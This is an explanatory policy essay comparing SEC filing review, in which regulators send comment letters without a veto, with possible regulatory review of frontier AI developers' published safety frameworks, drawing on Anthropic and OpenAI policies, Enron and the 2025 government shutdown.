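# Regulator Comments Without a Veto: SEC Filing Review as a Model for AI Safety Frameworks

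## What does it mean for a regulator to comment without a veto?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that set out how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Lawmakers have started to build rules around these documents, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis, finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish them. That leaves open what officials should do with a framework once they have one. A regulator could in principle treat frameworks the way staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, treat company filings. SEC staff read the filings, write to the companies with questions and later publish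 the exchange, without judging whether the business is a good one.

For example, a regulator might comment on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models. Its table of capability thresholds starts with AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An official could fairly ask whether that help is compared with a search engine, last year's models, or something else. A footnote to the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, but the first threshold has no such footnote. The official would write to Anthropic to ask which baseline applies and what test result would count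 as significant. Anthropic might add a footnote, or it might explain why it would rather not commit to a number. The regulator would then publish the question and the answer.

The wording is real, but the exchange is invented. The official could not at any point stop Anthropic from training or selling a model. The official's written question is a comment, which has no legal force of its own. A veto is the legal power to stop a document from taking effect, or an activity from going ahead, by withholding approval.

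### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that no two frameworks are alike. Most still include thresholds, tests, safeguards and rules for making decisions.

A threshold describes a capability that would call for extra precautions. Some thresholds are surprisingly exact. Anthropic has one for AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic works through the arithmetic in a footnote. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But Anthropic must also find it "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, which is not an exact test.

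For example, in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without human direction. Under OpenAI's rules, that finding triggers stronger safeguards.

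Developers test models to find out whether they have crossed a threshold. A framework may set how often this happens. The Korean company Naver, for example, committed to testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The content of the tests is harder to specify, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Safeguards are the precautions a developer takes. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic's include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

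Decision rules determine who can let a model proceed, and on what basis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee. A regulator would probably comment on the word "may", which leaves unclear whether the advisory group's review is required.

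### Why outsiders find frameworks hard to judge

Loose wording is the most obvious problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualifying even major actions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would tolerate.

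These scores need careful interpretation because the team works at SaferAI, which helped devise the measure. A low score also means that a commitment is missing from the company's written policy, not that the company does nothing. Anthropic's score seems to be based on a version of its policy that it has since replaced. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which may be the more telling figure because it suggests that at least some of the vagueness is a choice.

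A second difficulty is that the developer knows far more than anybody else. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gap also exists within companies, where board members and senior managers may not know whether the people implementing the framework are following it. The public sees only the published text and knows even less.

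The text under review can also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, two of them less than four weeks apart, so a slow reviewer could easily ask about a sentence that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the source of the "Critical" label, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The first useful question to OpenAI might be which document governs which decision.

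Revisions can also make weakened commitments hard to notice. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" throughout and removed a commitment to outside testing of safeguards. xAI gave no clear justification. Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. But it published its reasons at length, so people can dispute them instead of having to guess, as they do with xAI.

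### Between self-certification and approval

Regulator comment falls between two better-known arrangements. Under self-certification, the developer writes its framework, publishes it and declares that it has complied. Anthropic has proposed a transparency law of this type. Companies would post their framework on a public website and publish a summary of tests and safeguards with each new model, blacking out trade secrets, and would certify their own compliance.

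The opposite arrangement is approval regulation, which *Certified Safe* (2024) defines as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator agrees, based on experiments, that the product is safe. The paper sets out a detailed design modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one.

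| | Self-certification | Comment without a veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | The developer | The developer | The developer, to requirements the regulator sets |
| Who questions? | Anyone, but the developer owes no answer | Regulatory staff, in writing | Regulatory staff |
| Who decides? | The developer | The developer | The regulator |
| What happens on disagreement? | Critics object and the developer proceeds | Both positions go on the public record and the developer proceeds | The developer cannot proceed until the regulator agrees |

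Disclosure can be mandatory even when the regulator has no veto. Under any of the three columns, a law could require every frontier developer to publish a framework and could punish false statements in it. The middle column adds only someone whose job is to ask the developer questions, and a public record of the replies.

Real proposals tend to fit more than one column of the table. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a regulator that would set minimum standards for published frameworks and have emergency power to intervene, which goes well beyond comment. Anthropic's position has moved from one column to another, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the company now proposes an FAA-style testing regime. A government can also act as though it had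 a veto without passing a law that grants one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how, in June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

Commenting without a veto is much easier for a regulator than approving a model. Approval requires someone to define what "safe enough" requires and devise experiments that prove it, and *Certified Safe* counts both among the major obstacles to its own plan. A commenter can simply point out, for example, that a framework uses the word "significantly" without giving a baseline. The drawback is that a developer can send a polite, empty answer and release the model the next day.

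### What a reviewer can test

Lawyers distinguish disclosure review, in which officials check whether a document is clear and complete, from merit review, in which they judge whether the activity it describes is acceptable. In a disclosure review of an AI safety framework, an official might ask which test result would count as crossing a threshold. Asking whether the threshold is low enough would be merit review.

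A regulator without a veto can ask a developer to explain its reasoning and can publish the answer, but it cannot rule that the reasoning fails. A request for explanation can also question the decision itself. An official who asks "Why did you set the threshold there?" is formally requesting only a fuller explanation, but everyone involved can see that the question is about whether the threshold is right.

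When the regulator only comments on a share offering, investors read the document and decide whether to risk their own money. AI has no obvious equivalent, which is probably the weakest point in the analogy with securities. *Certified Safe* lists "highly distributed risks despite concentrated rewards" among the features that make the industry dangerous, and most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not buyers, so they cannot avoid the risk by declining to buy.

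For safety frameworks, it helps to divide the reviewer's task further, into judging whether the framework is clear, whether the company adheres to it, and whether it is adequate. Anthropic's first weapons threshold can illustrate all three.

- **Clarity** is whether readers can tell what the framework commits the developer to. Would two competent people agree on whether a given model had crossed the threshold?
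- **Adherence** is whether the developer follows the framework. Did Anthropic keep the classifiers and access controls running?
- **Adequacy** is whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. If Anthropic did everything it promised, would the chance of a catastrophic attack be small enough?

Homewood and colleagues distinguish adherence from adequacy in much the same way, and call a check of adherence a compliance review. They list sources a compliance reviewer might use, ranging from public documents and organisation charts to internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. An official can check clarity from the published text alone, but checking adherence properly requires access to information inside the company. An official who can only write letters has to take much of the company's answer on trust.

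Clarity still comes first, because the other tests depend on it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word or whether its planned responses would be enough. But a clear commitment can still fail the other tests. For example, a developer that clearly promised to test its models only once a decade, and kept that promise, would still be reckless.

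Comments without a veto can do a lot to make a framework clear, something to make the developer follow it, and little to make it adequate, and many people think adequacy matters most. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. Anthropic, a frontier developer, suggests a form of merit review in its own policy, where it writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

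### The nearest existing proposals

A short passage in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is the closest the research literature comes to describing comment without a veto. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that one of its systems is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. Unlike a safety framework, which covers a whole company, a safety case covers a single system. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

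Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with illustrative figures. The developer states an objective, for instance that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. It specifies the scope, such as a model open to anyone with a free account. It then argues, say, that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, breaks that claim into specific dangerous abilities the model lacks, and attaches test results for each. A safety case must also justify its thresholds, which a framework often does not do. The developer must show that the model stayed below the threshold and explain why models below it are safe to release.

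One proposal is that regulators could require developers to submit safety cases when they deploy frontier models, but have no formal power to penalise them or restrict deployment. Officials would learn current best practice, which would help them write rules for less advanced systems. The requirement could also be an interim measure, with the regulator gaining experience in reviewing safety cases and scaling up its enforcement powers only if evidence emerges that future models pose serious risk.

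The second reason is already weaker. Two years later, OpenAI has itself declared a model "Critical" in cybersecurity, so someone who accepts the reasoning behind the interim step could well argue that the evidence now exists and enforcement should begin. The argument from experience has held up better. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that safety cases are very hard to review well and can create false assurance, and a regulator that has never read one is unlikely to be good at approving them. There are also more safety cases to read now, since OpenAI reports that it has introduced them into its own process.

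In the passage, however, information flows only one way. Buhl and colleagues do not propose that officials write back with questions or publish the exchange. Nobody appears to have proposed SEC-style comment letters on AI safety frameworks by name. Despite its title, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) is about which AI matters companies should disclose to investors and how they should report incidents. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, draws on another part of securities regulation. He wants a watchdog modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokerage firms under the SEC's authority, with independent experts reviewing the AI models themselves (Claims Journal, 2026). SEC staff already comment on what companies tell investors about AI. *SEC Comment Letter Trend* (Mogilevich, Ho and Bee) counts at least 92 such comments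 since 2021 in a sample of letters.

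## How does an SEC filing review work?

Until 2002, no law specified how often the SEC had to review a public company's annual report. Its Division of Corporation Finance (CorpFin), which reviews company filings, aimed to review every company about once every three years but fell well short. In 2001 it reviewed 17 percent of annual reports, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron*, and more than half of all public companies had gone three years without a review.

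Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits. CorpFin staff had reviewed its annual report for 1997 but none of the three that followed. The committee argued that reviewing the later reports would have revealed several warning signs. For example, a footnote in the report for 2000 described a series of deals with an unnamed "related party", which turned out to be a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer controlled.

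Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. Section 408 requires the SEC to review every reporting company (one that must file regular reports with the agency) at least once every three years.

That minimum would not have caught Enron. Staff finished their last review of an Enron annual report in February 1999, so a three-year clock would have run until February 2002, two months after the bankruptcy. For a case like Enron's, the more useful part of section 408 is probably the list of factors that the SEC must consider when it schedules reviews. The US Code (2014) lists them as:

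- companies that have issued material restatements, which are corrections to published financial results that are big enough to matter to investors
- companies whose share prices are much more volatile than others'
- companies with the largest market capitalization, or total share value
- emerging companies with disparities in their price-to-earnings ratios, which compare the share price with profit per share
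- companies whose operations significantly affect an important sector of the economy
- any other factor the SEC considers relevant.

Enron was one of the country's largest companies and a major gas trader, so it would have met at least two of these criteria.

CorpFin has kept to the three-year minimum but has been much looser about the factors. An internal audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General, *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (August 2025), found that CorpFin's guidance on the factors had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only market capitalization. CorpFin had no written definition of "significant volatility", for example.

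### How staff choose what to read

Suppose a manufacturer files its annual report, Form 10-K. CorpFin assigns companies to offices by industry, so the report goes to accountants and lawyers who mostly read filings from other manufacturers.

The office may review the report because the three years are nearly up, which the company can roughly predict. Or it may carry out what CorpFin calls an elective review, because something about the company makes an earlier look worthwhile. The company can't predict that, because CorpFin does not disclose its selection criteria beyond the factors in section 408. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) says CorpFin withholds them to preserve the "integrity and effectiveness" of selection. Presumably a company that knew the criteria could write its report to avoid being selected.

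The auditors found that the reasons for elective reviews were often missing from CorpFin's own files, which is harder to defend than keeping those reasons from companies. Only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had picked a company. Without that record, it is hard to check whether staff are choosing the riskiest companies or just the familiar ones.

Staff then decide how much to read. In a full review, they read the entire filing. In a financial statement review, they read the accounts and related disclosures, including "management's discussion and analysis", where managers explain the results. A targeted review covers one or more specific issues, such as how a bank describes its exposure to falling office rents.

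Full reviews of annual reports are rare. The Inspector General found that two of the nine offices, Life Sciences and Energy and Transportation, completed none in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. A company can therefore receive its legally required review without anyone at the SEC reading its entire annual report.

### From first reading to closing letter

An examiner reads the filing first. According to the SEC's 2008 account, in nearly all cases a second person, whom CorpFin calls the reviewer, also reads it and checks the proposed comments. The second reading is meant to keep comments consistent across companies. In 2017 the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended a further control so that staff could trace every comment to an examiner's or reviewer's internal report before sending a letter.

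Examiners try to read as a potential investor would, and they look beyond the filing. The accounting firm PwC's guide, *The SEC Filing Review Process*, lists company websites, press releases and calls with stock analysts among the sources of comments. Staff can also draw on private information, such as whistleblower tips. If the manufacturer's chief executive tells analysts that one customer accounts for most of the company's growth, but the annual report never mentions that customer, the company can expect a question.

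Staff don't comment on every imperfection. They are supposed to consider whether more information would be material, or important, both to understanding the company's circumstances and to an investment decision. Deloitte's *A Roadmap to SEC Comment Letter Considerations Including Industry Insights* reports that CorpFin reviewed about 3,400 companies in its annual program in fiscal year 2024, and only about a quarter of those reviews led to a comment letter.

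Comments can ask for several different things. Staff might ask the manufacturer to:

- explain privately how it decides when a sale counts as revenue
- revise a confusing passage in the report it has already filed
- add a missing description of a lawsuit to that report
- describe its suppliers differently in next year's report.

A request for more information may never change the filing, because staff may only need help understanding it. Nelson (2008), in *New Developments in SEC's Comment Letter Process Reviewed*, noted that many comments concerned future filings and that staff only occasionally asked a company to amend or restate an existing one. It is easier for a company to agree to change a future filing, but investors have to wait for the improved version.

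SEC staff normally request an answer to a comment letter within ten business days. If the company needs longer, its lawyers can call the staff to ask for an extension, and staff may grant reasonable ones, according to an SEC handout for small businesses. Each letter lists the names and phone numbers of the people handling the review, so a company that does not understand a comment can call them before replying.

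The company replies in a response letter, usually comment by comment. It may defend what it wrote, and CorpFin says an explanation will often be enough to resolve a comment. If the company agrees to change a future report, PwC advises it to include a draft of the new wording in its reply, even if the draft's numbers are a year old. Staff can then object before the wording appears in a filing, which saves another exchange of letters.

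If the company's response leaves an issue unresolved, SEC staff send another comment letter. Each letter and its response count as one round, and a review can take several rounds. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports an average of 54 days from the first letter to the closing letter.

A company that thinks staff have got something wrong can ask them to reconsider at any point. The request needs no special form and can be made by phone. It normally goes to the chief of the office doing the review, but the company may involve CorpFin's deputy director or Director at any time. For accounting questions, it can also go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which is outside CorpFin and handles the application of accounting principles. All of these people work for the SEC, so the company can get a second opinion from more senior staff but not an independent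 review.

When the company has resolved all the comments on an annual report, CorpFin sends a letter confirming that its review is complete. For a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells securities to the public, the company instead asks the SEC to declare the statement effective, meaning that it takes legal effect and the sale can go ahead. In either case, CorpFin later publishes the letters.

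Some reviews end without the staff and the company reaching agreement. Audit Analytics' *What happens when a company doesn’t return or fully comply with an SEC comment letter?* describes a review that involved 17 letters over roughly 358 days. Staff told the company that they had read its responses and still had concerns about several issues, then ended the review without a closing letter.

### The rulebook behind the comments

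SEC staff base their comments on a large body of rules. Regulation S-K sets out what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, including a description of the business, the main risks and management's discussion of results. Regulation S-X governs the form and content of the financial statements. Accounting standards, known in the US as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), determine how companies calculate the numbers.

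Staff follow these rules closely in their comments. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, the most frequent subjects of comments on annual reports included management's discussion and analysis and "non-GAAP" measures, which are figures a company calculates in its own way, such as profit before certain costs. The SEC has rules on how companies may present such figures, so an examiner can check the filing against them.

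Some rules are so specific that checking whether a company has answered them is fairly mechanical. A 2020 law on foreign companies, for example, requires certain businesses to name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. Gerding (2024), then CorpFin's Director, reported in *The State of Disclosure Review* that the SEC had identified 174 companies subject to the law's requirements. Staff reviewed the disclosures of every one that filed an annual report and sent comments where information was missing or where a company's statements were vague about what they covered.

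Other rules leave more room for judgment, and staff can apply them to subjects their drafters never considered. Gerding noted that several existing disclosure rules could cover a company's use of AI, so CorpFin could start asking about it without a new rule. He said staff would look at whether a company clearly defined what it meant by AI and had a reasonable basis for its claims.

Reviews can also lead staff to explain the rules better. In 2022 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose how executive pay relates to financial performance. During the first year, staff used machine-readable tags to examine more than 2,400 of these disclosures, then read a random sample more closely. They sent some companies comments asking for changes in future filings and published guidance on recurring problems. Publishing guidance is more efficient than writing the same letter hundreds of times,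 and it also helps companies that never received a letter.

A regulator hoping to copy the SEC's process for AI safety frameworks would need to consider early on what rules its staff could cite. Unless lawmakers or the regulator had required developers to state their baselines, Anthropic could answer a question about its baseline for "significantly help" by saying that its policy was complete as written. The official would then have no standard to cite in response, which is rarely a problem for CorpFin's examiners.

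### An ordinary exchange

Most comment letters are about things that few people outside accounting would notice. The advisory firm Stout describes an exchange between the SEC and an unnamed company about the cost of sales, which is what a company spends to produce the goods it sells.

Large companies often divide their business into segments, such as medical products and industrial products, and report results for each. A recent accounting standard, ASU 2023-07, requires them to disclose more about each segment's expenses. Broadly, a company must disclose significant expenses that it regularly reports to its "chief operating decision maker", who is usually the chief executive. It must also disclose a significant expense that it leaves out of those reports if the chief executive could easily calculate the figure from what they contain.

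Staff and the company disagreed about whether this requirement covered cost of sales. The company replied that it did not track cost of sales by segment and so had nothing to disclose.

Staff did not accept this. The decision maker regularly reviewed both net sales and gross profit for each segment, and gross profit is net sales minus cost of sales. A hypothetical segment with net sales of $80 million and gross profit of $30 million must have a cost of sales of $50 million. Staff called cost of sales "easily computable", so the company had to evaluate whether to disclose it. If the cost is significant, the company adds a line for each segment in a note to the accounts.

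The change is small, but the argument is a good example of what a comment can achieve. The company gave a reason for leaving something out, and staff used the company's own account of its internal reports to show that the reason did not justify the omission. They didn't need to visit its offices or inspect its computer systems, and they expressed no view on whether $50 million was too much to spend.

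Segment reporting came up in nearly a quarter of the reviews Stout examined that had comment letters, largely because the standard was new and staff were checking whether companies understood it.

Enron went through a similar exchange long before its collapse. In the fall of 1992, SEC staff sent it three letters about its 1991 annual report. Among other things, they asked for more information about what it might have to pay to clean up pollution and raised concerns about its discussion of cash flows. Enron answered each letter and eventually amended the report to reflect the comments.

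### What a review does not establish

The SEC states two limits on its filing reviews. First, CorpFin "does not evaluate the merits of any transaction". A company with no revenue, a doubtful product and an inexperienced chief executive can sell shares to the public if it describes those facts properly. Staff may ask the company to explain more clearly how it expects to pay its debts, but they will not tell investors that the plan is bad or tell the company to find a better one.

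The second limit is that a review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate". The company and the others who prepared the filing remain responsible for its accuracy. In 2008, when Nelson was writing, companies under review had to state in writing that they would not use the staff's comments as a defense in later legal proceedings. Without that statement, a company that had misled investors might have argued that the SEC had read the filing and raised no objection.

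Enron shows why the second limit matters. When staff reviewed its annual report for 1997, they made 15 comments. In one, they asked whether Enron had put certain oil and gas exploration costs in the right part of its cash flow statement. Enron agreed to address the comments in future filings, and staff closed the review in February 1999. Investigators later established that Enron's financial statements were already inaccurate by 1997, but none of the 15 comments had much to do with the fraud.

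The examiners were not necessarily careless. Much of the false accounting involved separate entities that Enron had wrongly kept off its balance sheet, and the 1997 report did not mention them. An examiner can ask a company to explain its policy for recording revenue, but checking whether the company followed that policy for a particular sale takes an audit, with access to contracts and bank records. The SEC thought it could rely on Enron's numbers partly because the company had an auditor.

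SEC review mainly tests clarity, and a similar review of AI safety frameworks would too. But AI has no long-established profession of outside auditors to check whether a developer follows its own policy.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

After the August 2025 audit, CorpFin agreed to record its reasons for elective reviews and to work with the SEC's lawyers on final guidance for section 408. It had recently lost about a tenth of its review staff. When the federal government shut down that fall, staff had to stop work on filings they were already reviewing.

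Companies kept filing in the meantime. More than 1,000 registration statements had piled up by the time the government reopened in November, according to *Corp Fin’s Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026), a summary of staff remarks at a conference. Staff were then taking about 70 days to send first comments on a new registration statement. By March 2026 they had brought the average down to around 30 days, which is closer to normal.

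They managed this partly by pausing the annual reviews under section 408. CorpFin has since restarted them and says it will meet the legal requirement, though with fewer reviews than in earlier years. The choice makes sense because a delay immediately affects a company waiting to sell shares, but hardly anyone notices when staff read an old annual report six months late. It also suggests why Congress was right to set a legal minimum. Without one, routine reviews would be the obvious thing to drop whenever staff were short of time, as happened in the years before Enron collapsed.

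SEC staff can meet the three-year minimum for reviewing every company and still ask far fewer questions in some years than in others. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (2026) reports 1,485 comment-letter conversations about periodic filings in 2016, 545 in 2021 and 975 in 2024, using data from the research firm Audit Analytics. The three-year rule did not change during this period.

The number of published letters fell sharply again in 2025 (National Law Review, *SEC Comment Letters Are Still Telling Even as Volume Falls*, 2026). Some of that fall is probably due to a posting delay, because in March 2026 CorpFin was about five months behind in publishing completed correspondence. Staff may also have written fewer letters, but we can't yet tell from the public count how many fewer.

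Changes to the SEC's rules may have a more lasting effect. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told CorpFin to review Regulation S-K and invited public comment on any part of it. The aim is to focus on material information and stop requiring the rest. In *Coming Attractions From The SEC Division Of Corporation Finance*, CorpFin's Director, Moloney (2026), encouraged people to mark up the regulation's text and said that staff were working on a proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Supporters expect shorter filings and lower costs. But staff base their comments on what the rules require, so each requirement the SEC removes leaves examiners with fewer grounds for asking about that subject.

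## Why do companies answer comments that bind no one?

A company selling shares to the public for the first time answers SEC staff largely because, although they can't reject the business, it has usually filed its registration statement in a form that keeps it from taking effect until the SEC acts. A company that has just filed its annual report normally replies too, even though the report is already public and staff have nothing to hold up. The two companies have different reasons for replying, and only some of those reasons would apply to an AI developer.

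### The power to hold up a share sale

Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after the company files it, or earlier if the SEC agrees. The SEC (2025) has confirmed that this happens without any action by the agency or its staff. So a company could in theory ignore every comment and start selling shares about three weeks after filing.

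Few companies try this, mainly because the share price they set can become outdated during the wait. Suppose a company files a statement with a price of $20 a share, and the market then falls until buyers will pay only $17. The company has to amend the statement, which normally restarts the twenty days, and the market may move again before they end.

Companies avoid the problem by adding a short paragraph called a delaying amendment. It keeps the statement from taking effect until the SEC sets a date or the company files a further amendment choosing to let it take effect automatically. The company can then settle the staff's comments, test demand, and ask the SEC to make the statement effective on the day the company wants to set the price.

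A company that wants its registration to take effect on a particular date asks the SEC for acceleration. Under eCFR's *§ 230.461 Acceleration of effective date*, the company and the banks managing the sale make the request together. The SEC has to consider how much information about the company is already public, how easily people can understand the securities, and "the public interest and the protection of investors", according to the U.S. Code's *15 USC 77h*. A company that asks while a comment is still unanswered can expect to wait, and it may miss good market conditions for the sale.

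The company can end this dependence by removing the delaying amendment, but the SEC then has two formal powers it can use:

- A refusal order stops a registration statement from taking effect if it is incomplete or inaccurate on its face. The SEC must give notice within ten days of filing and offer a hearing.
- A stop order suspends a statement that contains an untrue material fact or omits a required one. The U.S. Code allows this at any time, again after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

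It is illegal to offer the securities while either order is in force. U.S. Code provisions on registration also make offers illegal during a public proceeding or examination under the same section as those orders, if the statement has not yet taken effect. The SEC can therefore block a sale before it has proved anything.

These orders come close to a veto, but the SEC can issue them only when information is false or missing. It must also lift a stop order once the company has made the required corrections.

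Formal proceedings are also slower and more unpleasant for both sides than a few rounds of letters. *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a 1959 appeals court ruling, describes an earlier case in which a man named Jones asked to withdraw his registration statement on the nineteenth day, just before it would have taken effect. The SEC refused and went to court to make him attend a hearing and hand over records. Jones won in the Supreme Court in 1936, but the appeals court in *Columbia General* distinguished his case and upheld the SEC's orders there.

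Some large companies already avoid the delay through automatic shelf registration, which lets them register securities that they may sell later. The registration statement takes effect immediately, without prior staff review, as Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026) explains. The SEC has proposed opening this route to more companies. Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Transformative Offering Reform* reports that about 74 percent of reporting companies would qualify, compared with about 36 percent now. Public comment closed in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the SEC will adopt the changes. If it does, staff will have less power over timing and will depend more on other sources of leverage.

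### What happened when the reviewers went home

The government shutdown of October and November 2025 gave companies a chance to skip the review. On September 30, the SEC (2025) announced that after 5:30 that evening it would be unable to act on acceleration requests until its funding resumed. The twenty-day rule still applied, so a company could either wait for the staff to return or remove its delaying amendment and go ahead without them.

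The price problem remained at first. MapLight Therapeutics, a biotech company, amended its filing on October 6 to include a fixed price, as IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* describes. Three days later, the SEC let filings take effect automatically without pricing information, so companies no longer had to file a final price and wait another twenty days, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025). Companies responded by filing deliberately wide price ranges.

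Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs During the Federal Government Shutdown* quotes SEC staff warning that companies with open comments should make the necessary changes before removing the delaying amendment.

Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*, counted the companies that chose the automatic route. The three, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, looked at filings on Forms S-1 and F-1 (the equivalent form for foreign companies) between October 1 and November 6. They found 132 filings with the wording for automatic effectiveness:

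| Type of filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resales of shares that investors already held | 51 |
| Traditional initial public offerings (IPOs) | 30 |
| IPOs of shell companies formed to buy another business | 20 |
| Further share sales by public companies | 10 |
| Direct listings | 2 |
| Other transactions | 19 |

The vast majority of filings on these forms kept the delaying amendment. About 73 percent of the 132 were amendments to earlier filings, and most of the companies going ahead with IPOs had made good progress with the SEC before the shutdown. Many had probably already answered most of the SEC's comments.

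Not every filing led to a completed sale, and a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025) found that only "a handful" of deals went through during the 43 days. Most companies avoided the route, partly because they wanted the SEC's final sign-off. One lawyer told Bloomberg that there was a real risk "unless you were really down to very few comments". Unilever postponed the spinoff of its Magnum ice cream business, citing the halt in reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 'Make IPOs Great Again' Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block*.

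When staff returned on November 13, they let companies on the automatic route continue. According to the staff answers reproduced in Morrison (2025), *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*, companies did not have to restore the delaying amendment but remained liable for false or misleading statements. Staff had earlier said they might ask companies to put the amendment back, but the new guidance omitted that warning, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025).

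The companies that went ahead did not do especially well. By November 21, MapLight and the two largest companies to use the route, Beta Technologies and Navan, all traded below their IPO prices. But the average return on that year's American IPOs had fallen within a week from more than 20 percent to 6.1 percent, so the lack of review may have contributed little to the declines.

Companies evidently saw some value in finishing the review, since more of them should have taken the chance to go ahead if fear of delay were the only reason to answer comments. Comparison with the previous long shutdown, in 2018–19, suggests that practical obstacles mattered too. Wang and colleagues found only 23 such filings then, and knew of none that took effect. In 2025 the shutdown was longer, the pricing rule was looser and the SEC's chairman was publicly encouraging companies to use the automatic route.

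The shutdown is still a poor test of a regulator that can only send comments. Companies knew that the SEC's staff would return and could then send more comments or recommend a stop order. An AI regulator limited to comments would have no power comparable to a stop order.

### Leverage over a report that is already public

CorpFin has less leverage over periodic reports, because its staff usually start reading them only after the company has published them. But the staff have several other ways to put pressure on companies that don't respond.

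One is a section of the annual report headed "Unresolved Staff Comments", known as Item 1B of Form 10-K. A company must describe the substance of a comment there if all of these conditions hold:

- The company is an accelerated or large accelerated filer, which roughly means that the public holds at least $75 million of its shares, or it is a "well-known seasoned issuer", the group that can now use automatic shelf registration.
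- Staff sent the comment in writing, about a periodic or current report, at least 180 days before the end of the company's fiscal year.
- The comment remains unresolved.
- The company believes the comment is material.

For a company whose year ends on December 31, the 180-day condition means the comment must have arrived by July 4. If staff write in September and the dispute is still open when the company files its annual report in February, Item 1B does not apply until the following year. Reviews with comment letters take 54 days on average, so most companies will never get near the limit. The condition probably works best as a deadline, since a company that drags out a dispute long enough has to tell its shareholders about it.

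Even then, the company decides whether the comment is material. It may also tell shareholders why it thinks the SEC's staff are mistaken.

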